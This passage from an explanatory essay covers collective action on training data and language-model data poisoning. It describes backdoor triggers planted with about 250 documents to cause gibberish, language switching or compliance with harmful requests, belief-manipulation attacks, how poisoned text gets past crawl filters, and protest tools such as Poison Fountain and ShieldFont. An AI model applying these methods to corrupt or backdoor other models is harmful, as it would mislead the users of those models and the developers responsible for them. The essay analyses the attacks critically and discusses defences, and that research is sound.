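If we also set Δ to 1, so that ordinary data opposes the group as strongly as possible, we get the simple version in the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023):

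S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ

Suppose the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data and the group supplies 1% of all data. Its guaranteed success is 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. If the signal instead occurs in 10% of ordinary data, the group must supply half of all the data to get the same guarantee, because (1 − α)/α must equal 1.

The critical mass is the smallest group that reaches a chosen level of success. Rearranging the formula shows that a group is large enough for success S if its share is at least ξ/(ξ + 1 − S).

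| Ordinary data containing the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 91% |

The critical mass therefore depends on how common the target is. A tiny group can attach a meaning to something that almost nobody else writes, but changing the meaning of something common takes a large share of the data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) summarise this part of the bound as "rarity × difficulty × mass".

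How strongly the ordinary data favors other labels can matter as much as how rare the signal is. If the ordinary examples containing the signal split 60 to 40 against the target label, Δ is only 0.2, and the group in the 10% case needs about 17% of the data instead of half. An imperfect learner weakens the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, the 1% group in the first case is guaranteed about 88% success instead of 90%.

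The bound is a guarantee, so a group that falls short of it may still succeed. For a 5% group in the 10% case, the formula gives a negative number, which doesn't predict the outcome. If the signal always took exactly the same form, the group would have only one input to influence, and with just over 9% of the data it would outnumber the opposing examples and succeed every time.

The group also has to estimate ξ and Δ without seeing the platform's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives a version of the bound that members can calculate by pooling their own data, with a margin for sampling error. Larger groups get better estimates as well as more influence.

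### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict which of ten IT skills each résumé should have. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the share of résumés that contained the dash and the target label.

When the group changed both the text and the label, the model reliably gave the target label to test résumés containing the dash. This required changing well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Spacing the dashes from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference, presumably because no ordinary résumé contained that dash.

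Members often can't choose their labels, so the researchers also tried changing only the text, adding the dash to some of the résumés that already had the target label. The model included the target among its predicted skills once about 10% of the résumés with that label contained the dash. Those résumés made up about 1% of the whole dataset when the target was database administrator, 2% for web developer and 5% for software developer, a label that half of the résumés had. But the group couldn't consistently make the target the model's first choice.

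The theory offers an explanation. Without control of labels, the bound for a perfect classifier becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p)/(pα)] × ξ

where p is the lowest probability of the target label for any ordinary input. If p is 10%, the group in the first worked case needs 9% of the data instead of 1%. If p is 1%, it needs 99%. In other words, a text-only strategy can fail when ordinary text already makes some other label almost certain. To check this, the researchers gave random labels to some of the training résumés, which raised p. Even a small fraction of random labels greatly increased the group's success.

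Longer training also helped the group, because a model trained for longer learns more of the patterns in its data, including the ones the group planted.

A group can succeed in this sense without its members benefiting. A freelancer earns more from the "web developer" tag only if the platform uses the tag to decide whom to promote.

### Promoting a song through playlists

A group may want to affect people who have never heard of it and won't use its signal. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who add a new song to their playlists, hoping a streaming service will recommend it to other listeners. They trained a public version of the recommendation model of Deezer, a large streaming service, on a million playlists made by Spotify users. To simulate the fans, they chose between 10 and 20,000 of the playlists at random and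 inserted the song once in each.

They measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists they had changed. An amplification of 1 means the model recommended the song in proportion to its presence in the training data.

| Where the group put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position in every playlist (best result) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
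| Random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Right after the playlist's least popular song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

All three strategies added the song the same number of times, so the large differences come entirely from placement. Nearly half of the songs in the dataset occurred only once. After such a song, the model has almost no evidence about what comes next, and a single insertion can outweigh it. The same principle applies in the bound, but here the group finds rare contexts that already exist instead of inventing a rare signal.

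Amplification peaked at about 25, when the group had 0.025% of the playlists. The song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data, but the model still recommended it for only about 0.6% of test playlists. Larger groups did better with a different strategy, placing the song just before popular ones. With 2% of the playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of test playlists.

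The best strategy for small groups requires knowing which songs are rare across the whole service. The researchers substituted Spotify's public play counts from 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. With these counts, a group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with full information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

The campaign did little damage to the recommendations overall. Even when a group had more than 3% of the playlists, recommending the new song displaced a relevant one less than 15% of the time. A company might therefore have little reason to stop such a campaign, or might not notice it.

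### Rival groups, mistakes and privacy

Real campaigns may have opponents. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each group succeeded almost every time when acting alone, but success rates could fall to nearly 25% when both acted at once. The groups interfered with each other when they used the same character for different labels.

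Two groups could also undermine each other by accident. In one test, the groups used different characters and wanted different labels, but the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, didn't recognise either character and treated them as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Neither group could have discovered the problem without access to the tokenizer.

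*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when several groups of equal size act on the same classifier. If they plant the same signal with the same label, they count as one large group. If their signals don't overlap, each group can rely only on its own share of the data, so four groups with 40% between them act as four groups of 10%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, no group is guaranteed to succeed, however large it is.

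The researchers then calculated the guarantees for four simulated groups that together controlled 40% of the data and used the same signal. When groups of similar size agreed on the label, the average guaranteed success was 97%. When they wanted different labels, it fell to nearly zero.

They also found that removing an association is harder than planting one. A group planting an association can choose a rare signal, which has little competing data, while a group removing one has to outweigh all the ordinary data that supports it. By this reasoning, the gardening society would find it easier to teach a model a new term for peat-free compost than to stop it from associating peat with good soil.

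Mistakes by members also make a group less effective. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues had some members of a résumé group insert the wrong character and choose a random label. For a group with 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as these mistakes became more common. Success fell much less when members used the wrong character but the right label.

A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.30% of the data against 0.225%), so its mistakes must have reduced its effect. The model may have treated the wrong characters as versions of the signal, in which case their random labels would have weakened the signal's link to the target. An organiser may therefore gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members,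 which is difficult.

Differential privacy also raises the critical mass. It is a way of training a model so that adding or removing any one person's record hardly changes the result. Developers usually do this by limiting how far each example can move the model at each step, then adding random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested the effect on résumés, two image datasets and bank marketing records. In all four datasets, groups needed a larger share of the data to succeed when privacy was stricter.

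Stricter privacy also made the company's own model less accurate, so a company that used it to block collective action would have to accept a worse model. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that companies were trying to do this. They note that developers have tended to apply the method during fine-tuning, after pretraining on public data. It may therefore be less of an obstacle to people who publish essays on the web than to users whose private data a company uses for fine-tuning.

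### Applying the theory to foundation models

A foundation model differs from the résumé classifier in several ways, and most of them make a group's task harder.

The first is control over labels. Pretraining uses no separate labels, so in a sense writers have more control than the freelancers. Someone who writes "Should I buy peat compost? No" supplies both the question and the answer. The playlist model also learned from sequences without labels, and a small group could still influence it. But an outside group has no direct control over post-training, which can override what the model learned from the essays.

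Filtering also affects how large a group must be, because α is the group's share of the data that the developer uses. A filter for pages full of symbols might remove a page with a strange dash every 20 words. Groups do best when their members all do exactly the same thing, but essays have to differ in wording to avoid being removed as duplicates, so the members lose some of the consistency that made the résumé groups effective.

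The most important difference is that a stance isn't tied to a rare marker. The freelancers could put the dash in their own résumés whenever they wanted the tag, but people who ask a chatbot about compost will use ordinary words. The signal therefore has to be the subject itself, and ξ becomes the share of the corpus that deals with it.

Suppose one page in a million is about whether to use peat compost, and 60% of those pages are in favour. A corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining set, which has 3.15 billion documents, would contain 3,150 such pages. If the model treated them all as answers to a single question, about 630 new essays against peat would even the balance. The society would need about 6,300 for the bound to guarantee 90% success across every way of asking. Either number is a tiny fraction of the corpus, and a large society might be able to write the smaller number. For a subject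 that takes up one page in a thousand, such as a major political issue, the same calculation gives between 630,000 and 6.3 million essays. Any such issue would also have organised groups on the other side.

Even the smaller numbers are probably too optimistic. Large models draw on text with related themes, so pages about gardening or climate in general would also compete with the essays. A language model also learns how likely each continuation is, whereas a classifier picks the most likely label. If the society wrote enough to match the competing text, the pretrained model might give each answer about half the time instead of switching to the society's answer.

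Nearly all text bears on a general disposition, so this case corresponds to the last row of the first table. In that row, ordinary data always contains the signal, and the group needs 91% of the data for its guarantee to hold.

A group's share of the data may also not be the right measure for rare signals. Hardt and colleagues used a single dataset, so their result could equally mean that a group needs nearly 0.5% of the data or that it needs about a hundred examples. In a pretraining set the size of Olmo 3's, 0.5% would be about 16 million documents. Hardt and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of examples can plant a hidden signal in a model with enough capacity to memorise them. A fixed number may also be enough for rare triggers in language models, since 250 crafted documents compromised models of different sizes.

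## What a few hundred corrupted documents can do

Data poisoning means placing corrupted or misleading examples in training data to change or damage a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many corrupted documents this takes. About 250 were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

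The researchers tried to train the model to write gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger, a rare phrase they had chosen, and to behave normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents containing the trigger and some gibberish through training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, and ran each combination three times.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training.

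The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but had about the same effect on both. They came to roughly 420,000 tokens, which one person could write. A writer with five million published words would add about 16 times as many tokens to a corpus.

The number of corrupted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two further tests. In one, researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate.

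Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviours planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They put the documents straight into the training set, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. Apertus's training set was about 58 times the size of their largest one. A model that produces nonsense after a phrase nobody uses still gives ordinary users the same answers as before.

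### Why the count can matter more than the share

A toy calculation shows why a trigger is so cheap. Suppose a model predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in training. Let k be the number of planted documents containing the phrase and m the number of ordinary documents containing it. The model also has a general habit of writing sensible text, which we can treat as c extra documents on the other side. The probability of the planted continuation is then

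k / (k + m + c)

If nobody else uses the trigger, m is zero and the size of the corpus has no effect. The habit c would explain why 250 documents worked but 100 did not.

Now suppose the phrase is ordinary and occurs in one document in a million. A corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 competing examples, and a corpus of ten billion contains 10,000, so outweighing them takes about ten times as many documents in the larger corpus. The same reasoning applies to the collective action bound.

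Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn from, which may offset some of the dilution of corrupted documents in their larger training sets.

### Preferences without a trigger

Most people who want to influence a model want to change its answers for all users, including those who have never heard of a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) called this belief manipulation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They planted product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson, and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. They then checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative on questions it had not seen in training.

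The planted answers became more likely in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after post-training. But the planted text amounted to 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the 100-billion-token training set. If the 100 comparisons shared this equally, each got about a million tokens, or 750,000 words on a question like which printer is better, far outweighing the ordinary text on that question. At the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, a campaign would need 15 billion tokens, more than twice the length of English Wikipedia.

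In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs at lower shares than Zhang and colleagues had, using three pairs of names: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. In the largest model, a 0.1% share raised this from 52.5% to 71.5%, and a 0.001% share still raised it to 63.7%.

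These shares look less important when converted into amounts of text. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 709-million-parameter model had about eleven times as much training data as the 65-million-parameter one.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the favoured name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
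| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, despite a roughly tenfold difference in share. So the amount may matter more than the share even without a trigger, at least for narrow questions. This is probably because little ordinary text directly compares Citroën with Renault, so not much contradicts the planted answers. Larger models may also learn more from each example.

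These results are somewhat encouraging for small groups with a narrow subject. They are much weaker evidence about widely debated questions, such as immigration or abortion, which neither study tested.

### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on example conversations, then trained them on which of two answers people prefer. Three of the four effects they had planted survived this post-training.

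| Planted effect | Needs a trigger? | Share of training data | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | 0.1% | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Writing gibberish | Yes | 0.001% | Survived |
| Revealing the text of a private prompt | Yes | 0.1% | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 0.1% | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | 0.1% | Survived |

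The 0.001% share in the second row was about a million tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents from the later study. This suggests that gibberish planted with a few hundred documents might also survive post-training, but this comparison isn't a direct test because the two studies used different documents and training sets.

Post-training probably left the gibberish in place because ordinary example conversations don't contain the trigger, so the model gets no examples of a better response to it. Safety training, by contrast, directly counters compliance with harmful requests. Even so, the models poisoned for compliance often became incoherent when the trigger appeared, so the poisoning had changed them, though not as intended. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn compliance, which is a more complicated behaviour than producing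 gibberish.

Graf and colleagues found that shifts in preferences were less durable. Fine-tuning on example conversations cut the 19-point shift in their largest model to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text was plain prose, without labels marking questions and answers, no measurable shift remained in the largest model.

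The two studies used different models, post-training data and comparisons, so it isn't clear why Zhang and colleagues found more persistence. But the plain-prose result matters for anyone who hopes to persuade a model by publishing essays, because essays are closer to plain prose than to chat transcripts.

### When the needed amount grows with the corpus

Some campaigns want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted, and measured how much the corruption raised perplexity on clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase was approximately

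damage ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it trains. Because the damage depends on the share, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less harm as the corpus grows. If everything else stays the same, doubling the corpus means doubling the corrupted text to do the same damage.

The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. A small corrupted share moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. As in the influence-function derivation, the clean model starts at a minimum, so a small step away raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the step. Halving the corrupted share should cut the damage to a quarter. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, which this smooth approximation can't explain.

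Halder and colleagues reproduced such exponents in a simplified model that they could solve exactly. Each example gives information about one of many features, and a few examples carry far more weight than the rest. A higher value of the parameter q means these heavy examples are rarer. The learner caps the weight of any example at a level τ. A high cap preserves the information in rare clean examples but lets corrupted examples do more harm, so the best cap balances the two effects.

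If each feature has only a few clean examples, one corrupted example can dominate it. The number of features affected is proportional to ε, and each has a squared error of about τ². Leaving out constants, the damage is

τ^(−q) + ετ²

where the first term is the clean information lost to the cap. Choosing the best τ gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the corrupted ones, and each feature shifts by only about ετ. The damage is then

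[τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ]²

and the best τ gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

When q is 2, these exponents are ½ and 1. If the corpus grows a hundredfold while the amount of corrupted text stays the same, the damage falls only tenfold where clean data is scarce, compared with a hundredfold where it is ample.

The theory doesn't include triggers, but it suggests how to reconcile its result with the 250 documents. A trigger is like a feature with no clean examples, so adding more text about other things doesn't correct it. The amount of data a campaign needs grows with the corpus when the new text bears on what the campaign is trying to change, and nearly all new text bears on a model's general quality. This is an inference from a very simplified model, and Halder and colleagues say future work still has to establish the assumptions that connect it to real language models.

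### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can even make a planted behaviour stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* by fine-tuning small language models on bird names. In 600 examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on these examples answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time.

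The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to about 72% but stayed low for everyone else. The exact percentages are uncertain because the scoring model was lenient, but the increase was large.

The likely explanation is that the original examples don't show what the old-fashioned names depend on. They could go with questions about birds or with Michael. The clean examples rule out questions about birds in general, which leaves Michael. Clarke and colleagues captured this in a formula for how strongly the trait appears after the trigger:

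L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q (unrelated to the q in the previous theory) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively.

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, where the planted trait was answering in German, the rate rose from 0% to 72%. The constants were chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the close match isn't strong evidence for the formula.

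In the German experiment, removing the names that served as triggers eliminated the effect, as did replacing all the matching clean data with general instructions. The model also needed about 500 poisoned examples, however much clean data it had. All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that the effect also occurs in pretraining. Pretraining data already contains vast amounts of clean text for contrast, which might be why adding more made little difference to the 250-document attack.

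These results make it risky for a developer to judge a dataset by testing it alone, since it might look harmless until it is combined with the rest of the training data. They also show that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't always stay nearly constant as the dataset grows. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, and concludes that the share of poisoned examples mattered.

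### How much gets through the filters

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training set like Olmo 3's. They simulated the posts on saved copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites.

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages studied. The software that extracts text from pages kept about 72% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the later filters. Out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 would have comments, 244 of those would keep the inserted text, and 13 would end up in the training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. A volunteer group is unlikely to manage this by hand, but automated accounts might.

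The filters weren't especially good at recognising planted text. Pages with ordinary comments passed the later filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. Rewriting pages with a language model before training made more of a difference, removing the signal from gibberish but preserving about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands. Attackers therefore face a trade-off, because those claims may not survive post-training, whereas gibberish survives it well.

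Developers could go further by removing comments altogether or by checking for text that appears on a page between one crawl and the next. According to Fortune (2025), Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, recommends checking sources more carefully, filtering more aggressively and testing finished models. Further training on clean data may also help, as it slowly weakened the planted behaviour in the language-switching experiment.

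### Poisoning as protest

Some people now want to use poisoning against AI companies. Users could do this by giving an assistant misleading ratings, but the best-known campaigns target the text and images that crawlers collect.

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to corrupted training data, which consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which the project considers a threat to humanity. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, research showing that small amounts of poison can be effective helped inspire the project.

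That research gives the project limited support, because the 250 documents planted a response to a trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. Training sets contain a great deal of working code, which counteracts the faulty examples, so the share of corrupted data probably matters. The project offers a practically endless supply of bad data, but crawlers have to collect it and filters have to let it through.

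Landymore reported no measured effect on a deployed model, and wrote that it was not yet known how many sites would take part or whether companies could easily remove the data. Developers can block known addresses and could run some of the code to check that it works. Subtle bugs would be harder to catch with a filter that checks only writing quality.

If the campaign succeeded, programmers with no part in the dispute could get faulty code from their AI assistants, and the people who use their software could suffer too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" from the wider movement. A protest against commercial AI could also do more harm to public-interest models and small language communities than to the largest companies. Graf and colleagues note that open projects are easier to target because they publish their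 sources and filtering tools, and that planted text could more easily dominate the data for languages with little text online.

The Reddit forum linked to the rabies story tries to plant absurd claims instead of faulty code. AdNews reports that such groups imitate first-person accounts, which AI developers value. The rabies claim reached a deployed product only through retrieval, but it could still mislead anyone who relied on the answer.

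ShieldFont is a free typeface that shows readers the correct words while the page's underlying code contains some different ones. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* gives the example of a knight who rides his horse into battle on screen but his "engine" in the code. About a quarter of the meaningful words change, but the sentences remain grammatical, so they may be harder for quality filters to detect than random text.

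Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* presents the font as a way to contaminate datasets, but the font's makers say they "do not claim it damages the model that trains on it". They say their goal is to make scraping too expensive to be worthwhile. A company can get around the font by reading the words from a screenshot or by using the font file to reverse the substitutions.

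For an author, ShieldFont is probably more useful for withholding text than for damaging a model. If a crawler collects the altered version of an essay, the model can't learn the argument as the author wrote it. But the font causes problems for people the author wants to reach. Screen readers read the wrong words aloud to visually impaired people, and the built-in workaround doesn't fully meet accessibility standards. Search engines, translation tools and copy-and-paste also use the altered text. An assistant that looked up such a page could repeat the altered claims to its users.

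Artists have similar tools for images. Glaze and Nightshade, from Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago, alter images in ways that people can't see but that cause image models to learn the wrong things from them. Fstoppers cites tests in which poisoned images made a model produce distorted or incorrect pictures, and says that such images are hard to find and remove once a developer has collected them. Those tests show that the method can work, but not that artists have changed a commercial image generator. If artists did change one, its other users would get the faulty pictures too.

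Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that manipulating AI systems in these ways counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. There is a practical reason to share that doubt. Protest pressures a company when the company knows what caused the harm and can end it by meeting a demand. Hidden poison may go unnoticed, and if it works, the protesters can't remove it from a trained model after the company agrees to their terms.

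## Volunteers editing Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors can influence training data openly because developers want the text, whereas people who poison training data have to hide their work. Most large published training sets include Wikipedia, quality filters are unlikely to reject it, and one edit can reach every company that copies the site.

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a small group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. They have made 125 tracked edits on 115 pages. These include the articles on McDonald's, the US senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of research on the group posted on the forum LessWrong.

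In *Small edits, large models* (June 2026), Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck used three tests to estimate the edits' effect on language models. They concluded that the campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address". Gnauck belongs to the group, and the researchers disclose their ties to animal welfare organisations.

### Three tests of 125 edits

The first test used TrackStar, which compares the direction in which training on a passage would change a model with the direction in which training on a question would. The researchers took 36 welfare passages and paired each with a passage on something else from the same article, such as the company's history. Using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, they scored all 72 passages against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket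 has.

For welfare questions, 68% of the top five passages were about welfare, whereas about half would be if a passage's subject made no difference. For the other questions the figure was 52%, which is no better than chance.

Both passages came from the same article, so the result can't be explained by the volunteers picking popular or well-written articles. But it is still unsurprising, because a passage about a supermarket's hens resembles a question about them, and a keyword search would probably have favoured the same passages. Researchers can also calculate a TrackStar score for any text, whether or not the model has trained on it, so the scores don't show that Llama learned anything from the edits.

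The second test used MAGIC, which estimates how a model would have changed if a document had been missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 documents, half from the volunteers' edits and half random extracts from other Wikipedia articles. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the welfare questions all came from the volunteers. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did.

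The chance of drawing ten of the volunteers' documents at random is less than one in a thousand for a single run, so luck can't explain this result. But the random extracts used for comparison had nothing to do with animals, so the test may show only that text about animal welfare helps a model to predict other text about animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) give much the same explanation for MAGIC's success here in a companion study, *Assert, don't describe*. When they tried MAGIC on pairs of welfare passages that differed in a single feature of their wording, the measured effects shrank towards zero as they added data, and the largest ones changed direction.

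The questions also appear to have had no answers attached, since the published examples are only questions and phrases, such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", with the company's name replaced. If so, MAGIC measured how well the model predicted the wording of a question, not what it would say in reply.

The rankings hint at which edits matter most. The passages that repeatedly came near the top had specific, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a charity's complaint about the group's slow progress, or a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position ranked lower. The pattern is loose, because the exact order changed from run to run.

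For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the 118 welfare passages and another on the 118 random extracts, then measured each copy's perplexity on both kinds of text.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the volunteers' passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random extracts | 12.4 | 11.4 |

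The copy trained on the volunteers' passages had 32% lower perplexity on welfare text than the other copy (8.4 against 12.4). Brazilek and colleagues take this as confirmation that the attribution scores reflect a causal effect. But the random extracts gave almost the same advantage (29%) on their own kind of text, because fine-tuning on almost any text makes a model better at predicting similar text.

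It is also unclear how much of the improvement was memorisation. The paper's abstract refers to "held-out" welfare text, meaning text not used in training, but its methods section describes testing the two copies on the same two sets of passages used to train them.

More importantly, perplexity doesn't measure stance. A trade magazine for egg producers would also train a model to predict phrases like "battery cage" and "phase-out", while arguing the opposite case. Brazilek and Dunn ran into this problem. They first used perplexity to compare ways of writing about animals, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions used nearly the same welfare terms, the effects almost disappeared, which suggests that the model had been learning the vocabulary.

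Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say they measured the quality of a model's predictions rather than a chatbot's responses in conversation, that their models were small, and that future work should compare the edits with welfare text by other writers.

### From 236 documents to a commercial model

They nevertheless argue that the effect persists in the largest models. They accept that a document's influence should shrink as the training data grows, but think the shrinkage is modest. Their calculation compares a commercial model trained on 15 trillion tokens with a small one trained on 1 trillion. They assume that the commercial developer gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and passes over it three times, so that the edits' influence falls only by a factor of

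15 ÷ (3 × 3 × 1) ≈ 1.7

They estimate the overall reduction at two- to fivefold and conclude that the edits have "already shaped how frontier language models handle animal welfare topics".

This calculation has the wrong starting point. The researchers measured the edits' effect in a fine-tuning set of 236 documents, half of which were the edits, rather than in a corpus of a trillion tokens. To see how different a real corpus is, suppose that each edit added 150 words, or 200 tokens, and allow the full ninefold weighting.

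125 × 200 = 25,000 tokens

25,000 × 9 = 225,000 tokens

225,000 ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0000015%

That is one token in about 67 million, compared with roughly one in two in the fine-tuning set. If the edits were five times as long, they would be one token in 13 million. Even the ninefold weighting is generous. Going through the whole corpus three times doesn't raise the edits' share, because the competing text is repeated too. Not every developer gives Wikipedia extra weight in pretraining, either. The Olmo 3 team used only about two-thirds of the Wikipedia text it had.

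The effect on a commercial model isn't necessarily tens of millions of times weaker, because few web pages discuss a particular supermarket's promises about eggs, and on such narrow subjects the amount of text seems to matter more than its share. But the volunteers also wrote a small amount. In their experiments, Graf and colleagues needed about 280,000 planted tokens to shift a model's brand preferences by 11 points. By the estimate above, the volunteers wrote about 25,000 tokens across 115 pages, or about 2,000 tokens per page even with the ninefold weighting.

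Brazilek and colleagues give two other reasons to expect the effect to last. Larger models memorise more of their training examples. The edits also sit inside articles about well-known companies, so a model may come to associate the company with the welfare issue. Both reasons are plausible, and a few sentences might be enough to create such an association when little other text covers the subject.

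Their remaining argument is that news reports, trade publications and campaigners' websites carry the same facts, and so reinforce the edits. This makes a model more likely to know about a broken promise on cage-free eggs, but less likely to know about it because of the volunteers. If the model would have learned the fact from the trade press anyway, the edit makes almost no difference. The edits should matter most where they bring together facts that are otherwise hard to find, but those edits also get the least reinforcement from other sources.

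A model can learn from an edit only if it was on the page when the developer copied Wikipedia. Retrieval can pick up later edits, so it may well matter more for someone asking about a restaurant chain today, but none of the three tests examined retrieval.

### Which wording shifts a stance

Brazilek and Dunn designed their own experiment to measure stance more directly. They wrote 1,000 pairs of roughly 140-character passages on topics such as fishing, laboratory animals and slaughter audits. The passages in a pair described the same situation but differed in one of ten linguistic features. In one pair, for example, a crew member finds an animal in a ventilation shaft, and the animal is "trembling, frightened" in one passage and "motionless" in the other.

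For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They tested both copies on 50 questions, each with two pre-written answers. One answer took the pro-welfare side, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, using nearly the same welfare vocabulary. The score was the average difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the two answers, so a higher score means a stronger preference for the pro-welfare side.

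The table shows how much higher or lower the score was when the training passages had the feature. The models were Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which is about seven times as large.

| Feature of the training text | 1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
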